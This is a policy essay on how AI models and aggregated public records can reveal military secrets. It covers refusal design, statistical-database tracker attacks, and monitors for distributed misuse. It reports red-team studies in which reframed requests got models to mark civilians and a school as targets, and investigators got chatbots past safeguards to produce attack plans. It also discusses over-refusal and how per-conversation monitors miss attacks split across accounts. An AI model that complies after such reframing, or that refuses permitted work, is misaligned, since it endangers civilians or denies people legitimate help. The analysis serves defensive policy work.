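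An attacker can also use bulk requests to aggregate information. In the *Taylor* case, the Army expected to notice anyone who collected its 168 units' readiness ratings one request at a time. It could not be as confident if each request came under a different name and in a different writing style.

Asking several offices for the same document can exploit inconsistent redaction, as happened by accident with the Cockell memo. Suppose five offices hold a copy and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving a sensitive phrase visible. If they redact independently, the chance that at least one leaves it visible is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If they all follow a single shared decision, the chance falls back to 10 percent.

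The existing rules on bulk requests are mainly about workload. An American agency may treat several requests from one person, or from people acting together, as a single request if it reasonably believes they amount to one. This gives the agency more time but isn't a ground for refusal. British authorities can add up the cost of similar requests that arrive within 60 working days and refuse them if the total passes a limit. A requester who uses many names can evade either rule.

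An agency should keep a searchable record of everything its offices release and compare each new document with it before release. A reviewer would then see that 60 units' ratings had already been released, even if the requests came under different names. Searches should ignore who made the requests, so that the record doesn't become a file on the agency's critics. The agency shouldn't refuse requests because a model wrote them, since reviewers can't reliably tell which ones those are, and a request for the price of shipping is equally legitimate whoever drafted it.

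### Using models to speed declassification

Governments also have too many old secrets for people to review. Rollings and Oard point out that checking for mosaic risks by hand is so expensive that much harmless material goes unreviewed and stays closed. Even an imperfect tool could help with this backlog.

The US State Department has tried a machine-learning model on diplomatic cables, which it must review for release after 25 years. It trained the model on its reviewers' earlier decisions and applied it to cables from 1997. Officials reported in 2023 that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time and that using it could reduce the reviewers' work by more than 60 percent.

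Those figures should be compared with a baseline. If reviewers release 95 percent of cables, a program that releases everything will agree with them 95 percent of the time. The type of error also matters greatly. With 100,000 cables, 98 percent agreement leaves 2,000 disagreements, which could be harmless cables the model would withhold or harmful ones it would release. Some disagreements may also be the human reviewer's mistake.

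Agreement with past decisions reveals little about the mosaic effect either. According to Rollings and Oard, almost all work on automatically detecting sensitive content involves judging each document in isolation. A model trained that way could approve both versions of the Cockell memo.

A sensible approach is for the model to sort the cables and find earlier releases that mention the same people, places and dates, while people decide the doubtful cases and check a random sample of the easy ones. The sample should include cables the model marked for withholding as well as those it marked for release. Checking only the releases would catch leaks but would not show how much the model withholds needlessly.

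### The cost of withholding too much

Overclassification is expensive, but nobody knows exactly how much it costs. ISOO estimated that the government's classification system cost about $18 billion in 2017, but that figure includes protecting information that should be secret. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. If that is roughly right, the government spends a lot on guards, safes, clearances and separate computer networks for information that could circulate freely.

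Secrecy also does harm that doesn't appear in a budget. An engineer without the right clearance can't learn from another programme's failed test, and an ally may buy an aircraft without seeing the latest audit. The public may not find out that a weapon is unreliable until soldiers are using it.

Reviewers have little reason to weigh the harm done by withholding a record. An official who releases a page that later helps an enemy may face an inquiry, while hardly anyone will notice if a harmless page is withheld. AI makes this imbalance worse, because "a model might combine it with something" can justify withholding almost any record. Agencies could counter it by requiring a reviewer who relies on the mosaic effect to write down the secret at risk, the items that would combine to reveal it, the results of a test with and without the new document, and a date for reviewing the decision. A later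 review would help because the signals company's sailing date will be useless to an enemy soon after the ship arrives, while the newspaper should still get an answer to its question about the price.

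## Deciding when a model should refuse

A reviewer deciding whether to release a document can ask the Army what it needs to hide. But a chatbot developer has to decide in advance which questions the model should refuse, usually without knowing what any army is hiding.

### Why this refusal is harder than most

Most refusals concern known hazards, such as the recipe for a nerve agent. The recipe is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and will be just as dangerous next year. A chemist can read the model's answer and tell whether it would work. The developer can therefore describe the forbidden content beforehand and train the model to recognise it.

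Suppose a user gives a chatbot the signals company's leave calendar, vaccination order and freight booking, and asks what is going on. Anyone may lawfully hold all three. The conclusion that the company is about to deploy is dangerous only if it is true, still secret and still useful to an enemy. The model can't check any of these conditions.

A list of secrets wouldn't solve the problem, because governments would have to give it to AI developers, and it would be more useful to a spy than any chatbot. A model trained to avoid the listed subjects would also reveal them by refusing to discuss them.

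The people asking are just as hard to tell apart. "Where is the carrier heading?" might come from a reporter checking a minister's statement, a sailor's wife, a shipping firm planning a route, an arms-control monitor or someone planning a drone attack. The attacker can also pose as any of the others.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model the same question and five of them mean harm. Refusing everyone is worthwhile only if answering one attacker does at least about 2,000 times as much harm as refusing one honest user. If four of the five attackers could get the answer elsewhere, refusing stops only one of them, and the threshold rises to about 10,000 times. Even at that higher threshold, a model should probably refuse to say where a warship in a war zone is now, but the harm from saying where it was last spring almost certainly falls below both thresholds.

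### What developers' policies cover

Developers' published rules mostly deal with related problems, namely weapons, the surveillance of individuals, and government customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the version in force since 12 November draws on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in surveillance and weapons development. The new rules forbid tracking people without their consent, live or by analysing data already collected, but still allow journalism and legal research, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026). Anthropic also forbids users to arm drones or develop weapons delivery systems.

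These rules apply to everyone who uses Claude, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, limit or suspend anyone it suspects of breaking them. However, IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic may adjust the rules for certain government customers if the contract and safeguards are strong enough.

OpenAI has separate rules for the public and for governments. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the public policy that took effect on 29 October 2025 requires OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by profiling them or aggregating information about them. In July 2026 they also prohibited developing, buying or using weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

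In July 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* set out principles for its work with governments. OpenAI won't support the use of force without appropriate human judgement, or mass domestic surveillance. But the principles do not exclude intelligence work or offensive military operations. They state that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the targeting process get closer review.

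OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets similar limits for classified networks: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Within those limits, a contract clause that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

The other three companies' rules for the public are broader. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services had a similar rule against persistent tracking, and xAI's acceptable use policy forbade violating people's privacy and developing weapons of mass destruction.

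All three companies also publish frontier safety policies, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the typical triggers as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy itself, or automate AI research, but not its ability to find military units.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 military contracts with Google and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to build prototypes for uses including military intelligence, for up to $200 million. xAI has since agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems, according to *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026).

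None of these clauses clearly covers a member of the public who asks a chatbot to work out a military operation from lawful data. OpenAI's principles for governments don't mention this case. The nearest rules protect individuals, so tracking a named general's phone would break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, but predicting where a tanker squadron will be tomorrow may break neither, unless the user reveals that the answer will be used to aim a weapon.

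Anthropic is aware of the mosaic effect despite this omission. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, it warned that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. The company was objecting to governments watching their own citizens, and it has not extended the argument to surveillance of governments by citizens or foreign powers.

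Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) makes the related argument that companies' red lines concentrate on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons, and so distract from tools already in use that help people select and prioritise targets. The same criticism applies to inference, because a model can do most of the work of locating a military unit without any involvement with weapons.

### How commercial models responded to military requests

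Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026) is the most relevant recent test of whether models follow rules on refusal. It covered 14 models from eight developers in three exercises.

In the first exercise, models marked targets in images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built the battlefield as a 3D scene with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and set up almost 200 camera views. The prompts asked the models to draw boxes around "military targets" or "military objectives". In the second exercise, models reported whether people were visible below an observer drone. After each positive report, a strike followed and the model saw the result. The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026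 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

Vals AI found that models seldom refused, and that classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers, never blocked any. When a model did refuse, reframing the request usually got around the refusal. Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) give figures showing that refusal rates varied widely between models.

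| Model | What it marked | Plain request | Reframed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At least one target in drone images | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least one target in drone images | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The school in Minab | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The school in Minab | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | The school in Minab | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | The school in Minab | 0% | 34% |

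When asked plainly, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each marked at least one target in the drone images 71 percent of the time. About half of all the models identified targets straight away, according to Terrill (2026) in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*.

Subtracting these marking rates from 100 doesn't give the refusal rate, because a model that marked nothing may have looked and seen no target. The school results come from 32 trials per condition, so the difference between 69 and 72 percent for Opus 5.5 is a single trial. A model that never marked the school in 32 trials could still do so up to about 9 percent of the time. The jump for GPT-6 Astra from 6 to 92 percent is far too large to be chance.

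In the survey exercise, most models continued after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations, seeing images of a strike's aftermath after 20 of its reports. The researchers didn't ask models to make the decision to strike, because models typically refuse. They also didn't measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, and they thought general-purpose models were still too slow for live targeting. A more immediate danger is that somebody could use these models to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train a faster system on the labels.

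Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it was changing how its models handle drones and drone software. In September, Anthropic had announced new classifiers against weapons development, but they evidently did not catch these requests, and the model complied.

The study is only indirect evidence about the mosaic effect, because marking a soldier in a photograph is different from inferring a secret from scattered records. But its requests were openly military, and if models often accept requests to mark military targets, they are unlikely to refuse one that mentions only a calendar, a clinic and a ship.

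### GAO's test of chatbot safeguards

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned two of the four to a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's October report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), says that each produced usable information, including specific places to attack, in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. Dille (2026) covered the results in November in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

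The safeguards responded in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but investigators got past them with common techniques. The systems had thus recognised the danger and still failed to stop a persistent user. Claude likewise refused at first to date the attack on Iran, but named a specific weekend when The Jerusalem Post's journalists simply persisted. With a mosaic request, safeguards may fail at an earlier stage, because the system has no reason to recognise a danger.

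GAO identified the platforms only by letter and gave each one a single scenario, so the results can't show which is safest. It also didn't ask a second group of investigators to plan the same attacks with a search engine, which would have shown how much the chatbots added. Officials from the four companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

### How a refusal can confirm a secret

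A model that refuses reliably can cause a different problem. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a squadron is about to leave for a particular base, and asks a chatbot to confirm it. The model refuses 90 percent of the time when a guess like this is right and 10 percent of the time when it is wrong. After a refusal, the chance that the guess is right is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69 percent.

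If the model answers normally, the chance falls to under 3 percent, so the user learns something either way. If the model refuses again in a new conversation, and the two attempts are independent, the chance rises to about 95 percent. A user who begins with ten equally likely bases can narrow the list by asking about each one, and can expect fewer than two refusals.

A model without access to secrets can't base its refusals on whether a guess is true, but its refusals can still correlate with the truth by accident. A developer might block questions about one operation after a government complains. The model might have been trained on a leaked document and treat its contents as sensitive. Or the developer might train it to refuse whenever it rates a guess as likely to be true, which seems cautious. In that last case, a user can infer from a refusal that the public evidence is strong, and then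 look for it.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's attempts to discourage press coverage, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that any existed. Lawyers call this a *Glomar response*. It works only if the agency also gives it when no records exist.

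For a chatbot, the equivalent is one fixed reply to a whole category of questions, such as the present or future position of any named military unit. The model has to give this reply regardless of where the unit is, whether the user's guess is right, and what the model itself estimates. It then refuses right and wrong guesses at the same rate, so a refusal gives a user who thinks a guess is 20 percent likely to be right no reason to change that estimate.

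Exceptions are safe if they depend only on what everyone can already see. If the Navy has announced that a carrier will visit Lisbon on Friday, the model can repeat the announcement. When the model refuses, it should be honest and say "I don't estimate where military units are" rather than "I don't know", which may be false if it has just worked out an answer. It also shouldn't show its reasoning before refusing, since a refusal protects little if the reasoning already contains the conclusion.

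The main drawback is that the rule makes the model refuse many harmless questions. It also prevents useful corrections. If a false rumour spreads that a ship is sailing into a war zone, the model can't tell a frightened family that the public evidence suggests otherwise. Somebody may also abuse the rule to hide widely known facts. American courts limit that risk for government agencies. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the appeals court required the CIA to explain its position publicly as fully as it could, and in 2013 the same court rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because officials had already discussed them in public. No court reviews a chatbot's refusals in this way, so the developer should at least publish the category and the reason for it.

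### The case for refusing and the case against

Supporters of refusal can point to how quickly models analyze data. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the effort analysis requires protects many people and facilities more than secrecy does. In one test, models matched accounts belonging to the same invented person across several social networks. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview completed its assessment in about 11 minutes.

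Another test used real posts from 2010 by 1,697 anonymised Twitter users. For 135 of them, at least one of six models reliably guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Anthropic judged 23 of these results to be mostly luck, which leaves 112, or less than 7 percent of the users. Most people were hard to find, but a program that can check everyone cheaply will find the few who are careless, and an attacker may need to find only one such soldier.

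Opponents of refusal argue that the information is already public and that an attacker can switch to an open-weight model. How much accuracy the attacker loses by switching depends on the task. When the models located photographs, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 385 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. With the Twitter posts, the median errors were 20 and 26 kilometres. An attacker refused by Claude would therefore lose a lot of accuracy when working from photographs but very little when working from text. Neither test involved military units, and Anthropic left live battlefield locations to future research.

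The second dispute is about whom a refusal protects. A pilot's life may depend on nobody working out the flight's route, but a government that has bombed a school also benefits if chatbots won't discuss its air operations. Investigators of the Minab strike need to examine the same kind of satellite images that Vals AI used and ask, as it did, which buildings look military.

Refusing only questions about the present and future would resolve much of this conflict, because most investigations concern past events. But misconduct can be ongoing. In the mid-2000s, journalists used plane spotters' logs and flight records to expose the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners while the programme was still running. They reconstructed past flights and didn't need to predict where the next plane would land, so a rule that protects only current and future positions would have left most of that work possible.

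Deciding whose secrets to protect is harder. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are American, but their users and the governments those users ask about are all over the world. OpenAI expects to give priority to the United States and its allies when choosing government partners, partly because American law binds it. But a public chatbot that applied the same preference would refuse questions about American ships and answer them about Indian or Brazilian ones. Refusing a question about an unidentified ship would also suggest to the user that the ship was American.

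Protecting every government equally also has a drawback. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, independent analysts used satellite images to show its forces gathering near the border. A chatbot that refused to discuss any army's movements would have kept that warning from the people who needed it. A better test is what the answer would let someone do, whether the forces are Russian, Ukrainian or American. "A force large enough to invade is near this border" helps civilians decide whether to leave, and few of them need the coordinates of a fuel convoy.

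### The Pentagon's wish for fewer refusals

Some users have good reasons to want answers that a public chatbot should withhold. An Army planner checking whether outsiders could discover the signals company's deployment needs a model that will try to do so. A medic may need frank answers about blast injuries. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and found that one model refused 98.2 percent of them. A model that refuses that often would be useless to a soldier, though this was the highest rate in the test and is little evidence of how a typical model behaves.

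By contrast, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that contract documents include a Pentagon request to OpenAI for a model that refuses fewer commands. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks seems to limit this. According to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War*, the company keeps control of its safety systems and won't supply models without guardrails.

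Fewer refusals make sense on a closed network where the developer knows the customer and someone logs what the model does. The planner and the medic both want information, and wrongly refusing them could lead to deaths. A request to rank people for attack needs more caution, even from an authorised user, because the Minab results suggest that a model that complies may include a school. A single target for the refusal rate would treat these requests alike, so the contract should specify which kinds of request the model must answer and which need a named person's approval. The military version also shouldn't set the standard for the public one, because the public version's developer can't tell whether a user is a planner or a spy.

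### A graded rule

Five considerations could guide a public chatbot, but each gives bad results if a developer relies on it alone.

| Consideration | Why it helps | Where it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Dates and positions soon lose their value | An officer's home address stays useful for years |
| Specificity | An attacker needs a place and a time, and most other users don't | A user can narrow down a general answer with more questions |
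| Risk to life | It excludes secrets that are merely embarrassing | Officials can claim that almost any military fact endangers somebody |
| Added help | Refusing what a simple search would find protects nobody | A model can't easily tell how much it is adding |
| User | Verified investigators and planners can get more | Strangers can lie, and many honest people can't prove who they are |

A workable rule is that the model should refuse when four conditions all hold: the answer would give a specific place or time for people or equipment, the information is current or concerns the future, someone could use it to kill or injure people, and neither an official announcement nor a simple search already provides it. If a less specific answer would still meet the user's need, the model should give that instead. If only the timing makes the information dangerous, the model should withhold it until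 the danger has passed. The model should help fully with all other requests.

The user's identity should matter least, because it is the easiest thing to fake. Developers can reasonably give more help to users they have verified, as OpenAI does when it gives some governments special access to its cyber-defence tools, but they shouldn't give anyone less help because of their nationality. Rules about single answers can't catch someone who spreads a forbidden question over many permitted ones, so that requires account-level monitoring.

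Four invented requests show how the rule works.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| A reporter supplies old satellite images and flight records, and asks whether an air raid last year hit an arms depot, as the government claimed | Full help |
| A shipping firm asks whether to avoid a strait next month because of a possible war | General analysis |
| An arms-control monitor asks for a day-by-day map of a missile brigade's movements in an exercise that is still under way | Delay |
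| A mother asks which port her son's signals company will reach next week | Refusal |

The reporter's request is specific and concerns loss of life, but the raid is over. The model should compare the images, point out anything that contradicts the official account and say how sure it is. If one of the records also reveals a pilot's home address, the model can leave it out without weakening the story.

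The shipping firm doesn't need to know where any warship is. The model can estimate the chance of fighting in the strait, list the public warnings and compare the cost of the longer route with that of the usual one. This may help an attacker slightly by showing that war is likely, but newspapers report that too.

The monitor has a legitimate purpose, but a current map could help somebody attack the brigade. The model could reconstruct movements only after a fixed delay, say 30 days, that applies to every unit in every country. If the delay varied by case, a long one would suggest that the unit was doing something important. But if the exercise is cover for an invasion, the map will arrive too late, so the model should still discuss the size of the exercise and compare it with earlier ones while it is going on.

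The mother's request is the most painful to refuse. She is much more likely to be a worried parent than a spy, but a spy could send the same message, and the answer would put the whole company at risk. The model should give her the same reply whether her son's company is deploying or staying at home. It can also direct her to the unit's family support office, which can check who she is and pass on a message to her son.

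## Detecting inference spread over many requests

An aggregation attack may contain no request that a model should refuse. Computer scientists encountered this problem in the 1970s in databases that give totals for groups but hide data about individuals.

### Two totals and a subtraction

Suppose a garrison has twelve companies, and an Army database gives vaccination totals for groups of companies but not for a single company. A user asks how many soldiers in all twelve have had the yellow fever vaccine, and the answer is 310. The user then asks about the eleven companies other than the signals company, and the answer is 196. Both questions are allowed, but together they reveal that 114 soldiers in the signals company, nearly everyone in it, have had the vaccine.

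*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a database can still reveal facts about individuals even if it refuses questions about both very small and very large groups. Large groups are a risk because subtracting the figure for eleven companies from the total for twelve gives the figure for the twelfth. In the paper's example, a college of twelve people has a database that answers only questions about groups of two to ten. An outsider who knows that Dodd is the college's only female professor of computer science can ask what the five women earn in total ($90,000) and what the four women who are not computer science professors earn ($75,000), then subtract to find that Dodd earns $15,000.

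That method needs a new pair of groups for each victim. Denning and colleagues also found a kind of group, the *general tracker*, that works against everyone in the database. If the smallest permitted group is k people out of n, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people will do. In the college, k is 2, so the seven men qualify. They earn $104,000, which with the women's $90,000 makes $194,000 for everybody. The outsider then asks for the total of each group with Dodd included:

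(men and Dodd) + (women and Dodd) − everybody = $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

The first two totals count everybody once and Dodd twice, so Dodd's salary is what remains.

Such groups are easy to find, usually just by guessing. Denning and colleagues cite Jan Schlörer's result that, under simple assumptions, more than 99 percent of the possible groups often work. Raising the minimum size doesn't help much, because the statistics become useless before the individual records become safe.

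### Four defences and their costs

In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlörer compared defences by how well they protect individuals, how much harmless information they hide and how much they cost to run.

| Defence | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Refuses questions about very small or very large groups | Almost nothing, but trackers defeat it |
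| Limit on overlap | Refuses a group that shares too many members with an earlier one | Most useful statistics, since a total for everybody overlaps with every other group |
| Query auditing | Keeps a record of past answers and refuses any new one that would isolate an individual | Computing time that grows with the square of the number of records |
| Added noise | Rounds answers, alters the data slightly or uses a random sample | Accuracy, especially for small groups |

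Query auditing would have prevented the disclosure in the vaccination example. After giving the total for twelve companies, the auditing program would refuse to give the total for eleven of them, because the difference would reveal the twelfth company's figure. It checks only which companies are in each group, not their figures, so the refusal doesn't reveal whether the signals company has had its vaccinations. But the method that Denning and Schlörer describe catches only exact disclosures about one individual. It would let a user learn the combined figure for two companies, and a user who already knew one company's figure could work out the other's.

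If the database adds new random noise to each answer, a user can repeat the question and average out the noise. The database therefore has to add the same error each time a user asks the same question, even in different words. Denning proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the group, which takes little computation and becomes more accurate as the group grows. No defence was good enough alone, so Denning and Schlörer recommended combining simple limits with noise, and checking the record of questions for attempts to get round them.

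These defences work because each question to the database picks out a definite set of records and each answer is a number, so a program can calculate what can be inferred from the answers given so far. Nobody has a formula for what can be inferred from a leave calendar and a freight booking, and adding noise to a sailing date just makes the date wrong. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on controlling what agents may do and concluded that limits on aggregation were one of two main gaps.

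### Why checking each document fails

US government staff are now getting AI assistants that can combine large numbers of documents. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. About 1.7 million people had used it by September, according to Michael Aaron Cody's opinion article *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). The Pentagon has approved all three products for sensitive unclassified data, but not for classified data.

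Suppose an assistant on a platform like this can search the files of the signals company's garrison. A clerk asks why the company has no drivers available in June. The assistant finds the leave calendar, the vaccination order and the freight booking, and replies that the company is probably deploying to a yellow fever region around 10 June. The clerk had permission to read all three documents, so every access check succeeded. But the Army may classify the connection between them, and the assistant has written it down on a system that isn't approved for secrets.

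Although the clerk could have reached the same conclusion without help, most clerks would never have opened the other two files. Unused access does little harm, but the assistant uses all of the clerk's access for every question. Someone who steals the clerk's password also gets a tool that will explain what the files mean.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) gives three reasons why AI makes the old problem harder. Nobody can specify in advance what a neural network will infer. An agent may choose its documents as it works, so nobody can approve the set beforehand. The person who receives the answer may not know which documents went into it. Tallam works for Kamiwaza, which sells AI systems to large organisations and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Kamiwaza's chief executive gives a sound civilian example in Alger's interview *Breaking Down "The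 Mosaic Effect"* (2026): an agent with legitimate access to a staff directory, project assignments and calendars could work out who is about to lose their job.

Existing rules mostly control what staff put into a chatbot. When GAO reviewed twelve agencies in 2025, all of those that allowed generative AI restricted it in some way, and two let staff use commercial tools only with public information. Such rules don't stop a chatbot from producing a secret itself. Cody reports that Pentagon officials told GAO a model could combine unclassified information from its training data and unintentionally produce classified information.

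### Remedies for internal assistants

A *sensitivity budget* assigns points to each document and stops the assistant before a task's total exceeds a limit. If the calendar counts for 2 points, the vaccination order 3 and the booking 3, a limit of 6 lets the assistant read any two of them but not all three. *MNC* (2026), a design for private agents that pass information to other systems, limits both each disclosure and the running total. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a budget in software that lets an outside model plan work on private files without seeing them. Across 60 tasks, no sensitive item reached the model, and the system lost less than 2.2 percent of its usefulness.

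That is a small drawback, but PlanTwin's budget limits what the model learns about each object and doesn't measure what several objects reveal together. Two well-chosen documents could reveal a deployment without exceeding the budget, while ten years of old leave calendars could use up every point and reveal nothing secret. If the budget resets with every task, a user can also easily exceed it by accident over a week's work. Preventing this would require tracking what the model learns by user and subject across tasks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes doing this even within one session as an open problem.

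Another remedy is to label documents and carry the labels over to the answer. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), an answer inherits the labels of everything the model read, so a summary of a secret document is also labelled secret. The drawback, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, is that after enough reading every answer carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one answer from another.

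Ordinary secrecy labels would fail in the clerk's case because all three documents are unclassified, so the answer would be labeled "unclassified" too. The labels would have to describe the content instead, such as "signals company: date" and "signals company: region", with a rule that an answer with both labels needs protection. Whoever writes that rule could start with the classification guides in which the Pentagon already requires officials to record their compilation decisions. Tallam cites a system that tracks which documents contributed to each result and enforces written rules of this kind. It raised compliance from 48 to 93 percent.

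A model can do the labelling, but its labels may vary between runs. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that labelling the same documents five times with an identical request changed between 13 and 124 decisions about who could read what. People should therefore check the labels on the most sensitive files.

A reviewer, human or machine, can also check the finished answer. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a second model receives the draft along with every record that might have influenced it, which helps it detect a paraphrased secret. This method comes closest to addressing the mosaic effect, because the reviewer examines the conclusion itself. It also allows a partial answer instead of a refusal. For example, the clerk could learn that the drivers are unavailable until further notice, but not why. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested answers whose detail depends on the reader's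 role, and disclosed the appropriate amount in 53 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 51 percent for other methods. Ninety percent is promising, but at 53 percent, nearly half the answers disclosed the wrong amount. The reviewing model's instructions also have to describe what the Army wants to hide, so the Army would have to protect them too.

Separating the data is the strongest remedy, but also the most disruptive. If the medical assistant can't read freight bookings, it can't combine them with vaccination orders. But a logistics officer planning the deployment needs both. Separation can also fail unnoticed. Tallam describes a business system in use that sometimes failed to connect a user to the right workspace and silently continued with wider access. The engineers fixed it by making the request fail instead.

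A sensible arrangement would keep a few kinds of record apart, such as medical and travel orders, and label combinations that officials have already identified, so that answers containing them go to a reviewer. Using up a budget should trigger an alert rather than block further requests, because running out of points is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Whatever else the Army does, it should record which documents went into each answer, so that it can find every copy of a conclusion the system should not have produced.

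### What the developer of a public model can see

The developer of a public chatbot has a harder job than the Army, because it has only its users' activity to go on.

| What the developer examines | What might suggest sustained assembly | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | It asks for a unit's exact place and time | A relative is worried |
| A conversation | The questions narrow from a region to a base to an hour | The user is following the news |
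| One account over time | It runs the same check on the same unit every morning | A reporter is covering a war |
| Linked accounts | Each collects a different part of one unit's record | A newsroom or a class is sharing the work |
| Tool calls, the searches and downloads a model makes for a user | They gather flight, shipping and contract records about one unit | An auditor is investigating military spending |

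No row is strong evidence by itself, and several together may still have one innocent cause, such as a newsroom covering a war. The developer's view can also be incomplete. If another company builds an app on the model, the app's thousands of users may appear to the developer as one business customer.

Most monitoring software checks one conversation at a time. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on hacking tasks divided among many accounts. The software caught these only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The paper's monitor gives each request a suspicion score, then groups similar requests regardless of who sent them. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack.

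In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55 percent. The improvement is modest, and it shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A public chatbot has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

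Requests used to infer a military unit's activities may also be harder to group than requests used for hacking. Brown and colleagues relied on features that the parts of an attack share because of its goal, whereas questions about a calendar, a clinic and a ship may have only the unit's name in common. A developer could group requests by the unit or place they mention, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) finds that even the results for ordinary misuse are scattered and hard to compare.

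### What developers' threat reports describe

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models. The best-known case of misuse spread over many requests is in an Anthropic report from November 2025, which Brown and colleagues summarise. Attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its coding agent against about thirty organisations worldwide. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

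OpenAI's October 2025 report is closer to surveillance research. It described banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users wanted help monitoring people. One asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. Others asked who funded a social media account critical of China and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI said the model gave those users only public information and did not identify the people they were looking for.

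The booking system would have been an aggregation attack on a whole population, and ChatGPT's part was to help write the proposal. Neither report describes a user inferring a military operation from public records. The reports also can't establish how common such use is, because they cover only what the developers noticed and chose to publish. The Uyghur proposal stated its purpose, so it was much easier to recognise than a series of questions about ships would be.

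### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are assembling a military secret. A monitor detects 99 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, which is far better than the monitors Brown and colleagues tested. It will flag 99 of the malicious users but also about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is malicious.

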